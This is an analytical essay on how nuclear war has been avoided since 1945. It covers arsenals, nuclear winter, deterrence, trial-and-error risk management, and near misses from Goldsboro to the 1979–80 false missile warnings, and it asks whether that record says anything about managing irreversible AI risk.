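# What the avoidance of nuclear war shows about managing irreversible risks, and whether it holds for AI

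## Nuclear weapons since 1945 and the argument drawn from them for AI

A nuclear weapon is a bomb or warhead that gets its energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei, sometimes combined with fusing light ones. The United States built the first, tested it in July 1945, and dropped two on Japan, at Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. *The impacts of war on health, human rights, and the environment* puts the immediate and short-term deaths from heat, blast and radiation at more than 200,000. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. In debates about artificial intelligence, some people now cite that record as evidence that humanity can handle a technology that leaves no room for a catastrophic mistake, while others cite it as a warning.

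The American monopoly lasted four years, until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. In November 1952 the United States detonated a thermonuclear device, in which a fission explosion sets off fusion, with a yield several hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955. In 1957 it flew the first intercontinental ballistic missile, a weapon that could make in about thirty minutes a journey that took a bomber many hours. From 1960 submarines carried nuclear missiles on patrol.

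### The warheads and who holds them

The world's stock of warheads peaked at approximately 70,300 in 1986. *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, which Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) update for the Federation of American Scientists, estimates it at 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. They note that most of the decline happened in the 1990s, although officials often credit recent arms control agreements for it. Their figures for the nine nuclear-armed states are below. The military stockpile consists of warheads that armed forces could use, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

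| State | First test | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1949 (as the Soviet Union) | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1945 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 1964 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 1960 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 1952 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 1974 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 1998 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | none acknowledged | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 2006 | 60 | 60 |
| All nine | | 9,745 | 12,187 |

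The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) gives the same totals in *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). This is weak confirmation, because Kristensen and Korda also write SIPRI's estimates. They infer most of the numbers from force structures and from how much plutonium and enriched uranium each state has probably made.

About 4,012 warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those are on high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American. The total number of warheads falls each year, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling old ones. The usable stockpile grew by roughly 130 in 2025, according to *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook (Kristensen and Korda, 2026). New START, the last treaty that capped American and Russian long-range forces, expired in February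 2026 without a successor.

### What a large nuclear war would do

The heat and blast of a nuclear explosion kill people nearby and start fires, and radioactive fallout spreads downwind. The wider danger is "nuclear winter". If many cities burn at once, the fires may merge into firestorms that lift soot into the stratosphere. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, but the stratosphere is above the weather, so soot there can stay for years. It can block sunlight and cool the ground until harvests fail, even in countries that had no part in the war.

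Scientists disagree about how severe the environmental effects of a nuclear war would be. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, used an exchange of 2,000 warheads as its large-scale case. The committee found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from detonation to famine. It ran no models of its own and was not asked to assess fallout. Ross (2025) reports in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that most researchers accept that a great deal of soot at high altitude would cool the planet, but disagree about whether so much would get there. Scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to expect severe cooling, while scientists at the laboratories that design American warheads tend to doubt it. Ross suspects that institutional interest partly explains this split, though he grants that the uncertainties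 are real.

That dispute also affects estimates of deaths. *Extinction of the human species* cites a calculation of more than 5 billion deaths after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan, alongside a rival model with much less soot. The 5 billion figure assumes 4,400 detonations, over twice the National Academies' large case, and a halt to international food trade. Florian Jehn, in Existential Crunch's *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (2026), cites research in which continued trade and fast adaptation prevent many or even all of the famine deaths, though he adds that nobody has worked out how trade would survive such a war. A United Nations scientific panel will report on these questions in 2027, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*. Even in the milder models the disaster would be irreversible,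 though human extinction as a direct result looks unlikely.

### Deterrence, first strike and second strike

Deterrence means preventing an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more from retaliation than it could gain from the attack. Attacking is not worthwhile when p × R is greater than G, where G is what the attacker hopes to gain, R is the damage retaliation would do to it, and p is the probability it assigns to retaliation. Nuclear retaliation would do so much damage that even a small p may be enough to deter an attack.

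But p falls towards zero if the victim has nothing left to retaliate with. A first strike is an attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear forces, and a second strike is the retaliation by whatever forces survive it. Kristensen and Korda recount that the states that first put nuclear missiles on submarines argued that this made for stability, because submarines are hard to find and no surprise attack could destroy them all. They add that modern submarine missiles fired from close to a rival's coast arrive much sooner than land-based ones, which makes a surprise attack easier.

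Crisis stability is the condition in which neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears that war is near. Weapons design can create or destroy it. In an invented example, two rivals each have 100 missiles in underground silos, and each must aim two warheads at a silo to be sure of destroying it. If every missile carries one warhead, neither side can disarm the other, because that would take 200 warheads. If every missile carries ten, an attacker can destroy all 100 silos with twenty missiles and keep eighty in reserve. This is dangerous even if neither government wants war, because each knows that whoever waits may lose all its missiles, and that the other side knows this too.

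Kristensen and Korda describe the same pressure on real decision makers, who might fire early in a crisis to avoid having their best weapons destroyed in the ground. One response is launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. Russia and the United States say they must keep missiles on high alert for this reason.

### One record, two arguments

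A comparison between nuclear weapons and AI has to specify which AI risk it covers. Some people fear that AI will suddenly become superintelligent, meaning far more capable than any human, and escape human control before anyone can react. Gradual AI risk is the possibility that AI causes irreversible harm over years of ordinary progress, without such a jump. For instance, successive generations of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time) might take over more and more of the running of companies, power grids and armies until people could no longer take the work back. Or each generation might make it a little easier to engineer a pandemic.

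The nuclear comparison suits the gradual version better, because the people who managed nuclear weapons also had years to build institutions. The comparison is still loose, because a slow loss of control might have no clear beginning, while everyone would notice the first detonation of a nuclear war.

The reassuring argument runs like this:

1. Nuclear war is an irreversible risk: nobody could undo its worst outcome, so those who manage it get no second attempt.
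2. Humanity has avoided nuclear war for 81 years.
3. Management avoided it, not chance.
4. Whatever made that management work is also present for AI, or people can build it.
5. So people can manage irreversible AI risk too.

Engineers usually make things safe by trial and error: they study each failure and correct it. They can't do this when the first failure would leave no chance for correction, and a pessimist may conclude that nothing can replace trial and error. Premises 1 to 3, if true, supply a counterexample to that view. The conclusion is only that people *can* manage the risk, not that they will.

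The alarming argument starts from the same history:

1. Nuclear war and the worst AI outcomes are both irreversible.
2. The world escaped nuclear war partly by luck.
3. Skill did contribute, but it relied on conditions that AI lacks: few states had the weapons, rivals could count each other's arsenals, and the weapons served their purpose without anyone firing them.
4. So the nuclear record gives no grounds for confidence about AI, and some grounds for expecting worse.

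The same events can support both reassurance and alarm about nuclear risk. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that probably had nuclear roles, and SIPRI reports that both governments then took steps to avoid escalation. A reader could be reassured that two nuclear-armed states stopped in time, or alarmed that one of them may have bombed part of the other's nuclear force.

Nuclear war seems plainly irreversible, but it is less clear what managing such a risk involves or how far nuclear managers really had to do without practice. The 81 years without nuclear war are a matter of record, but they could have followed from a low yearly risk or from a moderate one and good luck. How strongly this second premise supports the argument depends partly on how likely such a stretch would be in each case. Whether management deserves the credit depends on what deterrence, safeguards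 and treaties contributed, and on the near misses, the events that could have led to nuclear war by a path that someone can describe.

The claim that AI has the same advantages, or could acquire them, raises the most questions. These questions are how many actors there are and whether they can see what the others are doing, what it means that people use AI daily but keep nuclear weapons in reserve, and whether rival AI powers could deter one another.

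Refuting the reassuring argument is easier than showing that AI is unmanageable. The reassuring argument assumes both that nuclear weapons were managed successfully and that the causes of that success carry over to AI, so it fails if either assumption is false. Even then, AI might be governable by means that nobody ever tried on nuclear weapons, and the nuclear record would provide no evidence about them.

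### How researchers use the comparison

Scholars who draw on nuclear history for AI have mostly asked more practical questions than whether to feel confident. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that explicitly draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain and sorts them into four problem areas.

Some works study the years around the first bomb, when physicists such as Leó Szilárd tried to keep fission research secret and American officials proposed handing dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected that proposal, the Baruch Plan, and several scholars conclude from this that rivals will refuse any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

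International security scholars study technology races, the spread of dangerous capabilities and strategic stability, including proposals for deterrence between AI powers. Most of them reject the label "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy.

Many proposals for international AI institutions and agreements take the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear materials, as their model. Most analyses also stress the limits of this approach, because software is much harder to monitor than uranium. Some authors therefore propose tracking the advanced chips needed to train AI. Hatz reports that controlling chips may no longer help much once someone releases a trained model's weights (the numbers that make it up), a problem with no exact equivalent in the nuclear case.

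The **domestic safety regulation** group borrows from the rules for nuclear power plants, such as the requirement that an operator show in advance that risks stay below a set threshold. Hatz calls this group quite optimistic. Of all the groups, it has the least to do with nuclear war.

Critics of the analogy say that nuclear weapons and AI differ too much. Hatz replies that the analogy is useful in three ways that do not require close similarity. It gives analysts concepts, such as deterrence and stability, for describing exactly how AI differs from nuclear weapons. It offers cautionary lessons, and it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. It also widens the range of policies that people will discuss, since statesmen once seriously considered international control of atomic energy.

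Her defence is persuasive as far as it goes, but it does not help the reassuring argument. That argument claims that what worked for warheads is also present for AI, which requires a close similarity that her three functions do not need. Her list of commonly cited differences counts against such a similarity: AI is intangible and moves fast, private companies dominate it, outsiders struggle to verify anything about it, and no shared shock like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its risks. The alarming argument can draw directly on her second function.

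Hatz left out works that made no explicit recommendations for governing AI or reducing its risks, so an essay arguing only that humanity survived the bomb and will survive AI would not have qualified. The 43 works therefore cannot show how common that argument is or how well its defenders make it.

Hatz reports two more cautions from the scholars she reviewed. Toby Ord, who studied the Manhattan Project, notes that history offers no direct counterfactuals. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied the failed plans for international control, warn about drawing conclusions from a single case. Both cautions apply most strongly to the premise that management rather than chance prevented nuclear war, because nobody can rerun the Cold War with worse management and see whether it ends differently.

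## What it means to manage a risk without trial and error

Both arguments from the nuclear record begin with the claim that nobody gets a second attempt at preventing a nuclear war. That claim is easier to judge after seeing how people manage risks when they do get second attempts.

### What trial and error needs

In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how the United States regulates hazardous civilian technologies. They describe learning from error as trying something, observing the outcome, and trying something new to correct any bad results. In a simple example from their history of pesticides, American orchardists began spraying in the 1870s, and beekeepers then noticed that their bees were dying. Entomologists enclosed a tree and its bees in netting, sprayed it as usual, and found that a high percentage of the bees died. By the 1890s experts were advising farmers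 not to spray until the trees finished blossoming, and orchardists quickly took the advice.

Four things made this possible:

- The failure was survivable. The beekeepers lost bees, but they were still there to complain and the orchardists were still there to change their methods.
- Failures were frequent, and they followed soon after the spraying.
- People could attribute them. The netting ruled out other causes.
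- The failures were like the one that people feared. Dead bees were the very harm that the beekeepers wanted to stop.

Each of these conditions can fail separately. Persuasive evidence against the pesticide DDT took about twenty-five years to accumulate. In 1925 newspapers wrongly blamed an epidemic around Philadelphia on spray residues. Frequency matters because a rare fault takes a long time to show up. If a fault brings down one flight in a million and airlines fly 100,000 times a day, investigators will have a wreck to examine about every ten days. A fault that starts one war in a century gives them one case to examine in a hundred years. Likeness is the easiest condition to overlook. A refinery that studies every cut and sprained ankle may learn nothing about explosions.

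Morone and Woodhouse expected trial and error to work badly for pesticides, but found that it worked better than they had believed possible. Long delays slowed learning but did not stop it. They attribute the result partly to nature, which had so far been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected.

### The case against demanding trials without errors

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that giving up trial and error meant giving up most of what makes people safe. He made this case most fully in the book *Searching for Safety* (1988), but he had already argued it in a letter written days after the March 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station. The letter, *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), responded to the suggestion that the accident had refuted his earlier attack on the pursuit of zero risk.

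He used "trial without error" to mean a rule that nobody may try anything without a guarantee against harm. He argued that nobody can meet this rule, because there is no end to the hypothetical harms they would have to rule out. The steam engine would have failed the test. The rule would also block the usual way things become safe. First models are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because people have seen the first ones fail, so fewer trials leave more errors uncorrected. Refusing a technology also carries risk, since people will use something else or go without. Finally, the cost of guarding against everything drives out small operators and leaves a few large organisations that all respond in the same way, which makes an unforeseen failure more likely to become a catastrophe.

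Wildavsky wanted more resilience, which he defined as the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. He contrasted it with anticipation, or preventing difficulties beforehand, though he did not want to abolish anticipation. For energy, he recommended guarding against the most likely or most dangerous harms and keeping several sources of power, so that no single surprise could do too much damage. According to *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (Short, 1990), a review essay on *Searching for Safety* and other books, he preferred anticipation only where people can predict what is coming and know what to do about it.

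The book's "rule of sacrifice" holds that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks. The rule fits a market in which firms fail, or an industry with many reactors, but it assumes that the whole survives when a part fails. Short questions this assumption, warning that damage to the biosphere may be approaching a threshold beyond which recovery is impossible. He also notes that backups help only if they do not fail for the same reason as the thing they back up. Both conditions are doubtful in a large-scale nuclear war, which could destroy the hospitals, harvests and governments that a country would need to recover, along with those of its neighbours.

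Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) allowed for something like this in *The Prophylactic Presidency*. They imagine a society that distrusts its institutions so much, or is so precariously placed, that the slightest error might spread into catastrophe. Such a society, they write, would need to anticipate the difficulties it could not recover from.

### Bostrom's claim, and where it conflicts with Wildavsky's

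The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 essay *Existential Risks* defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Bostrom argues that the approach to such risks "cannot be one of trial-and-error", because there is no opportunity to learn from the error. He calls instead for foresight about new threats and a willingness to take preventive action and bear its costs.

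He adds that this is hard because people formed their attitudes to danger through repeated disasters that humanity survived, including epidemics, earthquakes and two world wars. Nobody has witnessed an existential disaster, so the institutions and norms that grew out of survivable disasters may not suit existential ones, and people may not fear an existential disaster in proportion to its size.

Wildavsky and Bostrom agree that trial and error is sensible when an outcome is plainly recoverable, and that someone has to anticipate the outcome when it plainly isn't. They disagree about cases that nobody can classify with confidence. Bostrom judges these by the probability that people should assign given what they know now. On whether a nuclear war would exterminate humankind, he says it is enough that we can't be sure it wouldn't. Wildavsky objects that an imaginative critic can say the same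 of almost anything new, and nobody can prove a negative.

Bostrom's partial answer is that a risk is more serious when its probability is substantial, so far-fetched harms count for less. But someone still has to estimate the probability, and without experience the estimate must come from theory. Wildavsky had already written, "If experience is unsafe, only theory is left." He meant this as an argument against excessive caution, but it is equally a reason for worry. If theory is a poor guide, an irreversible risk is still unsafe to experiment with, and people will probably manage it badly. Bostrom's essay does not show that foresight is good enough. The nuclear case interests both sides because it is a long attempt to manage such a risk mostly by anticipation.

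### What makes a risk irreversible

Managers can try again after the worst outcome only if there are still institutions that can find out what went wrong and something left for them to protect. An irreversible risk, which rules this out, is easily confused with one that is merely very large, very rare or very expensive. Permanent loss alone doesn't make a risk irreversible in this sense. Every death is permanent for the person who dies, and some pollution lasts for centuries, but institutions can usually survive these losses and learn from them.

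Reactor accidents like Three Mile Island and Chernobyl are costly and rare, but they are not irreversible in the sense used here, because people could still learn from them. Three Mile Island was a financial disaster for the plant's owner and exposed faults in management, maintenance, operation and design. Yet Morone and Woodhouse report that people living within fifty miles received, on average, a dose less than 1 percent of what they get each year from natural background radiation. Everyone who needed to learn from the accident survived. Chernobyl in 1986 was far worse, and a large area around the plant remains closed, but engineers still changed the other reactors of the same design.

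The destruction of one city is much harder to look at in this way, but the answer is similar. Bostrom would call it a local terminal risk, meaning that it is final for its victims but not for humanity. Hiroshima's people rebuilt their city, and governments everywhere studied what had happened there. But a detonation today might not remain the only one. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Scouras (2021) counts any detonation, in war or by accident, as the event to worry about, because each might draw in the major nuclear states. He also objects to estimates such as "two attacks per decade", since the first attack and the reaction to it would change the odds of the next. If the second came hours after the first, governments could not learn from the first in time to prevent it.

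Bostrom wrote that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk, but that was before researchers produced the disputed estimates of famine after such a war. Even if those estimates are right, most states would probably still exist afterwards and could change their policies. India and Pakistan might not get the chance. A regional war is therefore the borderline case, because it is irreversible for the countries that fight it, while other countries might learn from the disaster.

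The doubt mostly disappears for a full nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia. Some people would probably survive, and they might well decide never to build such weapons again. But the governments, laboratories and armed forces that had been managing the risk would be gone or unrecognisable, along with much of what they were protecting. That loss would be irreversible whether or not it met Bostrom's stricter definition, and the rest of the argument depends on this case.

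### The trials that nuclear managers did have

The people who managed nuclear weapons did have some feedback. They saw from Hiroshima and Nagasaki what a bomb does to a city, including the radiation sickness that killed people in the following weeks. The bombings also gave later leaders a picture of what to avoid. But Japan had no nuclear weapons, so nobody learned from the bombings how a government that could retaliate would respond.

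Nuclear weapons testing involved trial and error, and the errors could harm people who had not agreed to the tests. On 1 March 1954 the United States detonated a thermonuclear device code-named Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons, meaning the energy of 6 million tons of TNT. The yield was 15 megatons because one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel contributed a great deal, when they had assumed it would contribute almost nothing. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders on atolls downwind and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Weapons designers corrected their physics, and the public learned about fallout.

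Weapons accidents were another kind of trial, though an unintended one. American bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. In both crashes, the conventional explosives in some of the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. Engineers could study what impact and fire do to a warhead and design against those effects.

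The most direct attempt to rehearse nuclear war was the war game, in which people play the leaders on each side and take turns making their decisions. In June 1983 the Pentagon ran a two-week game called Proud Prophet, in which the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, John Vessey, secretly took part. According to the strategist Paul Bracken, the American side tried limited nuclear strikes to persuade the Soviet side to stop, but the Soviet side retaliated massively. The game ended in an all-out exchange, with half a billion simulated deaths from the first strikes alone. Bracken says that senior officials lost much of their interest in limited nuclear war as a result.

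It is debatable how much they should have concluded from the game, since Americans played the Soviet leaders and every player knew that nobody would die. Another team might have stopped escalating. But the game did show that a plan that depended on the enemy's restraint could fail in the hands of the people who would have had to carry it out, which was useful to learn before a war. No game, test or accident has shown how a nuclear war between major powers would start, or whether anyone could stop it.

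### Substitutes for experience

When people can't risk a failure even once, they have to learn how to avoid it without experiencing it. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some physicists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which Bostrom counts as the first man-made existential risk. Theory was the only possible guide to whether it would. Others calculated that it could not, using physics that experimenters had checked on a small scale, and they were right. But nine years later, with much more experience, the designers of Castle Bravo were wrong by a factor of two and a half about the yield of a reaction they intended to produce. Even people with a good theory can miss something important without knowing it until they check.

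| Substitute | What people can learn from it | What they cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Which outcomes would break well-tested laws, and which dangers to look for | Whether its assumptions hold where nobody has checked them |
| Simulation, including war games | What follows from stated assumptions, and which options planners had missed | What frightened leaders would do with real lives at stake |
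| Tests of components | Whether a warhead, a sensor or a lock works as designed | How all the parts and the people behave together in a crisis |
| Near misses | That a particular path to disaster exists, and what blocked it that time | How likely the remaining steps were, and which paths nobody has noticed |
| Partial catastrophes | What the harm is like for real people and places | Whether a much larger one would differ in kind |

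Near misses look like the most promising evidence, because they involve real people and real weapons. In *Historical Case Study*, the political scientist Andrew Bennett points out that airlines and anaesthetists have greatly reduced their accidents by studying incidents that nearly became accidents. They have many such incidents, they can usually identify the causes, and hardly anyone is trying to crash a plane or kill a patient. Studies of nuclear near misses lack these advantages, because few cases are known, governments have strong reasons to hide them, and a leader might choose to start a nuclear war. Bennett still thinks case studies are worthwhile, since they can reveal the steps by which a war might come about, but he does not expect them to yield a precise probability.

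Scouras is similarly cautious, and considers the existing estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war questionable because they rest on intuition or very simple analysis. He and his colleagues examine case studies, expert judgement, engineers' methods for calculating the chance of a chain of faults, and the theory of complex systems. Combining methods helps somewhat, but Short's warning about backups applies here too, because methods that rely on the same secretive governments for information may all be wrong together.

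Evidence about a risk can also emerge decades too late for people to act on it. During the Cold War, American strategists worried most about a massive surprise attack. From records released since then, Scouras concludes that accidents, false alarms and misunderstandings were arguably the more likely route to nuclear use. One of the most serious incidents, aboard a Soviet submarine in 1962, became public only in 2002.

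### Nuclear learning as a change of belief

Managers may collect a lot of information without changing how they think. In *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, the American political scientist Joseph Nye (1987) centred his account of the Cold War on the difference between simple and complex learning. In simple learning, people use new information to adjust their means. In complex learning, they see that their goals conflict with one another or with their chosen means, and they change their priorities. Nye borrowed the distinction from the organisational learning researchers Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who called the two kinds single-loop and double-loop learning.

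A small case in his notes illustrates the simple kind. The US Air Force wanted to put missiles on trains but doubted that keeping the trains in garrison was safe. After seeing the Soviet Union do this with a new missile, it decided that the method might be safe enough. The Air Force had improved a tactic without changing the purpose of the missiles.

Complex learning concerns what nuclear weapons are for. In 1965 a Soviet general, Talenskii, wrote that no illusion was more dangerous than the idea that thermonuclear war could still serve as an instrument of politics. This was a different belief about war for an officer trained to plan victories. A lieutenant colonel named Rybkin objected that rejecting the possibility of victory in advance would disarm soldiers morally. So a state does not learn all at once, and it matters whose view prevails. Nye found different degrees of learning in five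 areas: the destructive power of the weapons, the problem of controlling them, their spread to other states, the stability of the arms race, and the forces that deterrence required. He also found that learning and shared rules influenced each other. Rivals who negotiated limits came to understand the danger better, which gave them more reason to agree on further limits.

Learning in Nye's sense, a change in what people think, is the most hopeful answer to the claim that people can't learn about a disaster without having one. Soviet and American officials changed some of their deepest beliefs about nuclear war without fighting one. But people can also change their minds in the wrong direction. Orchardists who delayed their spraying could count the bees afterward, but a government that concludes its rival will back down in a crisis, or that it can control a limited nuclear exchange, can't check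 that belief without going through the crisis itself.

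## Near misses: what counts as one and what the record contains

Nuclear-armed governments have never fought a nuclear war with one another, but accidents, false alarms and crises have taken them part of the way there. Those events are the closest thing they have to practice. Lists of them often mix very different events, though. The same list may include a plane crash that dropped two hydrogen bombs on North Carolina and the failure of a 46-cent computer chip, and it isn't obvious that either came close to causing a nuclear war.

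### A test for near misses

Anyone who calls a particular event a near miss should be able to do four things:

1. Name the path, meaning the steps that would have led from the event to the use of a nuclear weapon.
2. List the barriers on it, meaning whatever could have stopped the sequence, such as a switch, a second sensor or an officer's refusal.
3. Say which barriers failed.
4. Say which barrier held, and how anyone knows that it did.

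Barriers operate in sequence, so when one stops an incident, the later ones go untested. If a duty officer dismisses a false alarm, nobody learns what the president would have done.

Counting the barriers that were left can mislead about how close an event came to nuclear war, because barriers can fail together. For example, if three barriers remain and each fails one time in ten, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 1,000 when they fail independently. But if all three are people looking at the same false display, the second and third may fail almost whenever the first does, and the chance is nearer 1 in 10. Nobody has measured these probabilities for real events.

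The barriers also differ with the kind of event. In a weapon accident, a warhead falls or burns, and the barriers to an explosion that nobody ordered are mostly mechanical. In a false alarm, people who can launch weapons, or advise a leader to, receive evidence of an attack that isn't happening. The barriers are other evidence or their own doubts. In a crisis, the conflict is real, and a government may decide to use nuclear weapons, or a local commander may use them without permission, although no machine has malfunctioned. A false alarm is more dangerous during a crisis than in a quiet week, because people already half expect an attack.

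### Goldsboro, 1961

On 24 January 1961 an American B-52 bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up in the air near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of its eight crew died. As the plane came apart, the forces pulled out one bomb's arming pins, as a deliberate release would have. The bomb's parachute opened, its timers ran and its batteries came on. When the bomb hit the ground, a sensor in its nose sent the signal to fire. There was no nuclear explosion because a switch that the crew controlled from the cockpit was still set to "safe".

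Parker Jones, a safety engineer at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the bomb's non-nuclear parts, reviewed the accident in 1969. He concluded that this one low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe, and that a short circuit during the break-up could plausibly have bypassed it. His memo became public in 2013. Defenders of the design reply that the switch was there to prevent a detonation and that it worked. Investigators found the corresponding switch on the other bomb in the "armed" position, but engineers attributed this to the impact, and other steps in that bomb's sequence had not happened.

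Goldsboro easily passes the test as a near miss for an accidental explosion, because engineers could recover the bomb and inspect each barrier. It is a much weaker near miss for nuclear war. Officials would have had to mistake an explosion in North Carolina for a Soviet attack even though their radar showed no missiles or bombers, and there is no evidence about how they would have reacted.

### The Cuban crisis, 1962

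In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and his military chiefs pressed him to attack. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. The day before, separate events in three places could each have led to the use of nuclear weapons.

**Submarine B-59.** The Soviet Union had sent four submarines towards Cuba, each with at least one nuclear torpedo. American ships found B-59 and dropped practice depth charges as a signal to surface. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), the best-known collection of such cases, reports that Washington had told Moscow about these signals but that nobody had told the submarines. B-59 had also lost radio contact with Moscow. According to Vadim Orlov, an officer on board,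 the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might already have begun and said that they would "blast them now". Another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, persuaded him to surface and wait for instructions.

Almost every part of this account is open to dispute. The story of Savitsky's outburst rests on Orlov's recollections, published forty years later. Arkhipov died before they appeared, and in a 1997 talk he said the danger came after B-59 surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it and fired nearby. Lewis and colleagues write that using the torpedo required the consent of three officers on B-59, and they cite another submarine's captain as saying that orders allowed its use if depth charges broke the hull. Other evidence indicates that only Moscow could release the torpedoes. Lewis and colleagues also write that each submarine carried three nuclear torpedoes, while most accounts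 give one.

If Orlov was right, only one man's persuasion kept Savitsky from firing a nuclear torpedo at an American warship, and the Americans didn't know the torpedo existed. If Orlov overstated how far Savitsky went, the submarine was further from a launch, but the same sequence of events could still have led to one. On a sister submarine, B-130, Captain Nikolai Shumkov also ordered torpedoes readied, mainly because he feared that the political officer on board would report him for reluctance. A second officer can therefore make a captain more willing to seem aggressive, as well as restrain him.

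During the Cuban missile crisis, Captain Charles Maultsby was flying an American U-2 spy plane to the North Pole to collect traces of Soviet nuclear tests. The northern lights made it hard to steer by the stars, and he strayed into Soviet airspace over Siberia just before 8 a.m., Alaska time. Voices he could not identify told him over the radio to turn further into Soviet territory. Soviet fighters chased him for 300 miles until they had to refuel. Two American fighters took off to escort him home, carrying nuclear missiles instead of conventional ones because of the crisis alert. In principle only the president could authorise their use, but each pilot flew alone and could fire by pressing a few buttons. The Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, heard that the U-2 was lost more than an hour and a half after it crossed the border.

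Those two American pilots might have used nuclear weapons, but they never met the Soviet fighters. In a letter to Kennedy, Khrushchev raised another way the incident could have led to nuclear use, asking whether his forces might easily have mistaken the intruder for a nuclear bomber. He had an obvious interest in making the incident sound dangerous, and no public evidence shows that Soviet commanders made that mistake. The episode does show that control had already passed down to the pilots in the air before anyone in Washington knew there was a problem.

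During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet Union had about 100 tactical nuclear warheads in Cuba for use against an invading force, in addition to the missiles that American spy planes had photographed. American officials learned of these warheads only in 1992. On 27 October, British military chiefs heard that the United States planned to invade two days later. An invasion could have led a Soviet commander to use a tactical warhead on the landing troops, and the United States would have been under great pressure to respond with nuclear weapons.

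Historians disagree about whether the Soviet commander on the island, Issa Pliyev, had earlier received permission to use these weapons if he lost contact with Moscow. By 27 October Moscow had forbidden their use without its explicit order. Nobody knows whether his troops would have obeyed under bombardment during a landing. This was never tested because Kennedy was reluctant to invade, though he did not know that an invasion could lead to the weapons' use. No equipment malfunctioned and no one disobeyed orders, so a search for errors or breaches of procedure would miss this case.

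### False missile warnings, 1979 and 1980

The best-documented false alarms come from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated them for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. Their description of the system is essentially a list of barriers.

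Satellites detected the heat of a missile's engine, and radars on the ground then tracked the missile itself. The two relied on different physics, so a fault or a trick of the light that fooled one was unlikely to fool the other. The data reached four command posts, including NORAD's in Colorado, the Pentagon's, and that of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. Officers then had three levels of formal conference:

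| Conference | Who joined | Times held, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display, routine | Duty officers | 3,703 |
| Missile display, possible threat to North America | Duty officers | 147 |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | 0 |

One of the four threat assessments followed real launches in a Soviet submarine exercise in March 1980, which produced an unusual predicted flight path. In October 1979 a radar misidentified a falling piece of a rocket as a submarine missile. William Odom, the military assistant to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, was among those who received a call. He found it "chilling" and wondered how to use the four or five minutes that remained, according to *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* by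 the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that obtains and publishes secret government records.

The most convincing false alarm came on 9 November 1979. Software that simulated a Soviet attack was running as a test and crossed into the live warning display, for reasons that NORAD's commander later said nobody could reproduce. This account, which Burr (2012) draws from the declassified record in *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, is less reassuring than newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The simulation had the features of a real all-out strike, and it appeared at all four command posts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Missile crews went on heightened alert, bomber crews went to their planes, and at least ten fighters took off. The president's airborne command post also took off,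 without the president on board. Officers stood down after they checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two missiles coming from submarines, and soon 200. In less than two minutes, according to a chronology published by the National Security Archive, bomber crews had orders to start their engines. Later the Pentagon's display falsely showed that 220 land-based missiles had already landed. The cause was a chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's messages to the other command posts. NORAD tested the lines by constantly sending messages formatted like real attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s.

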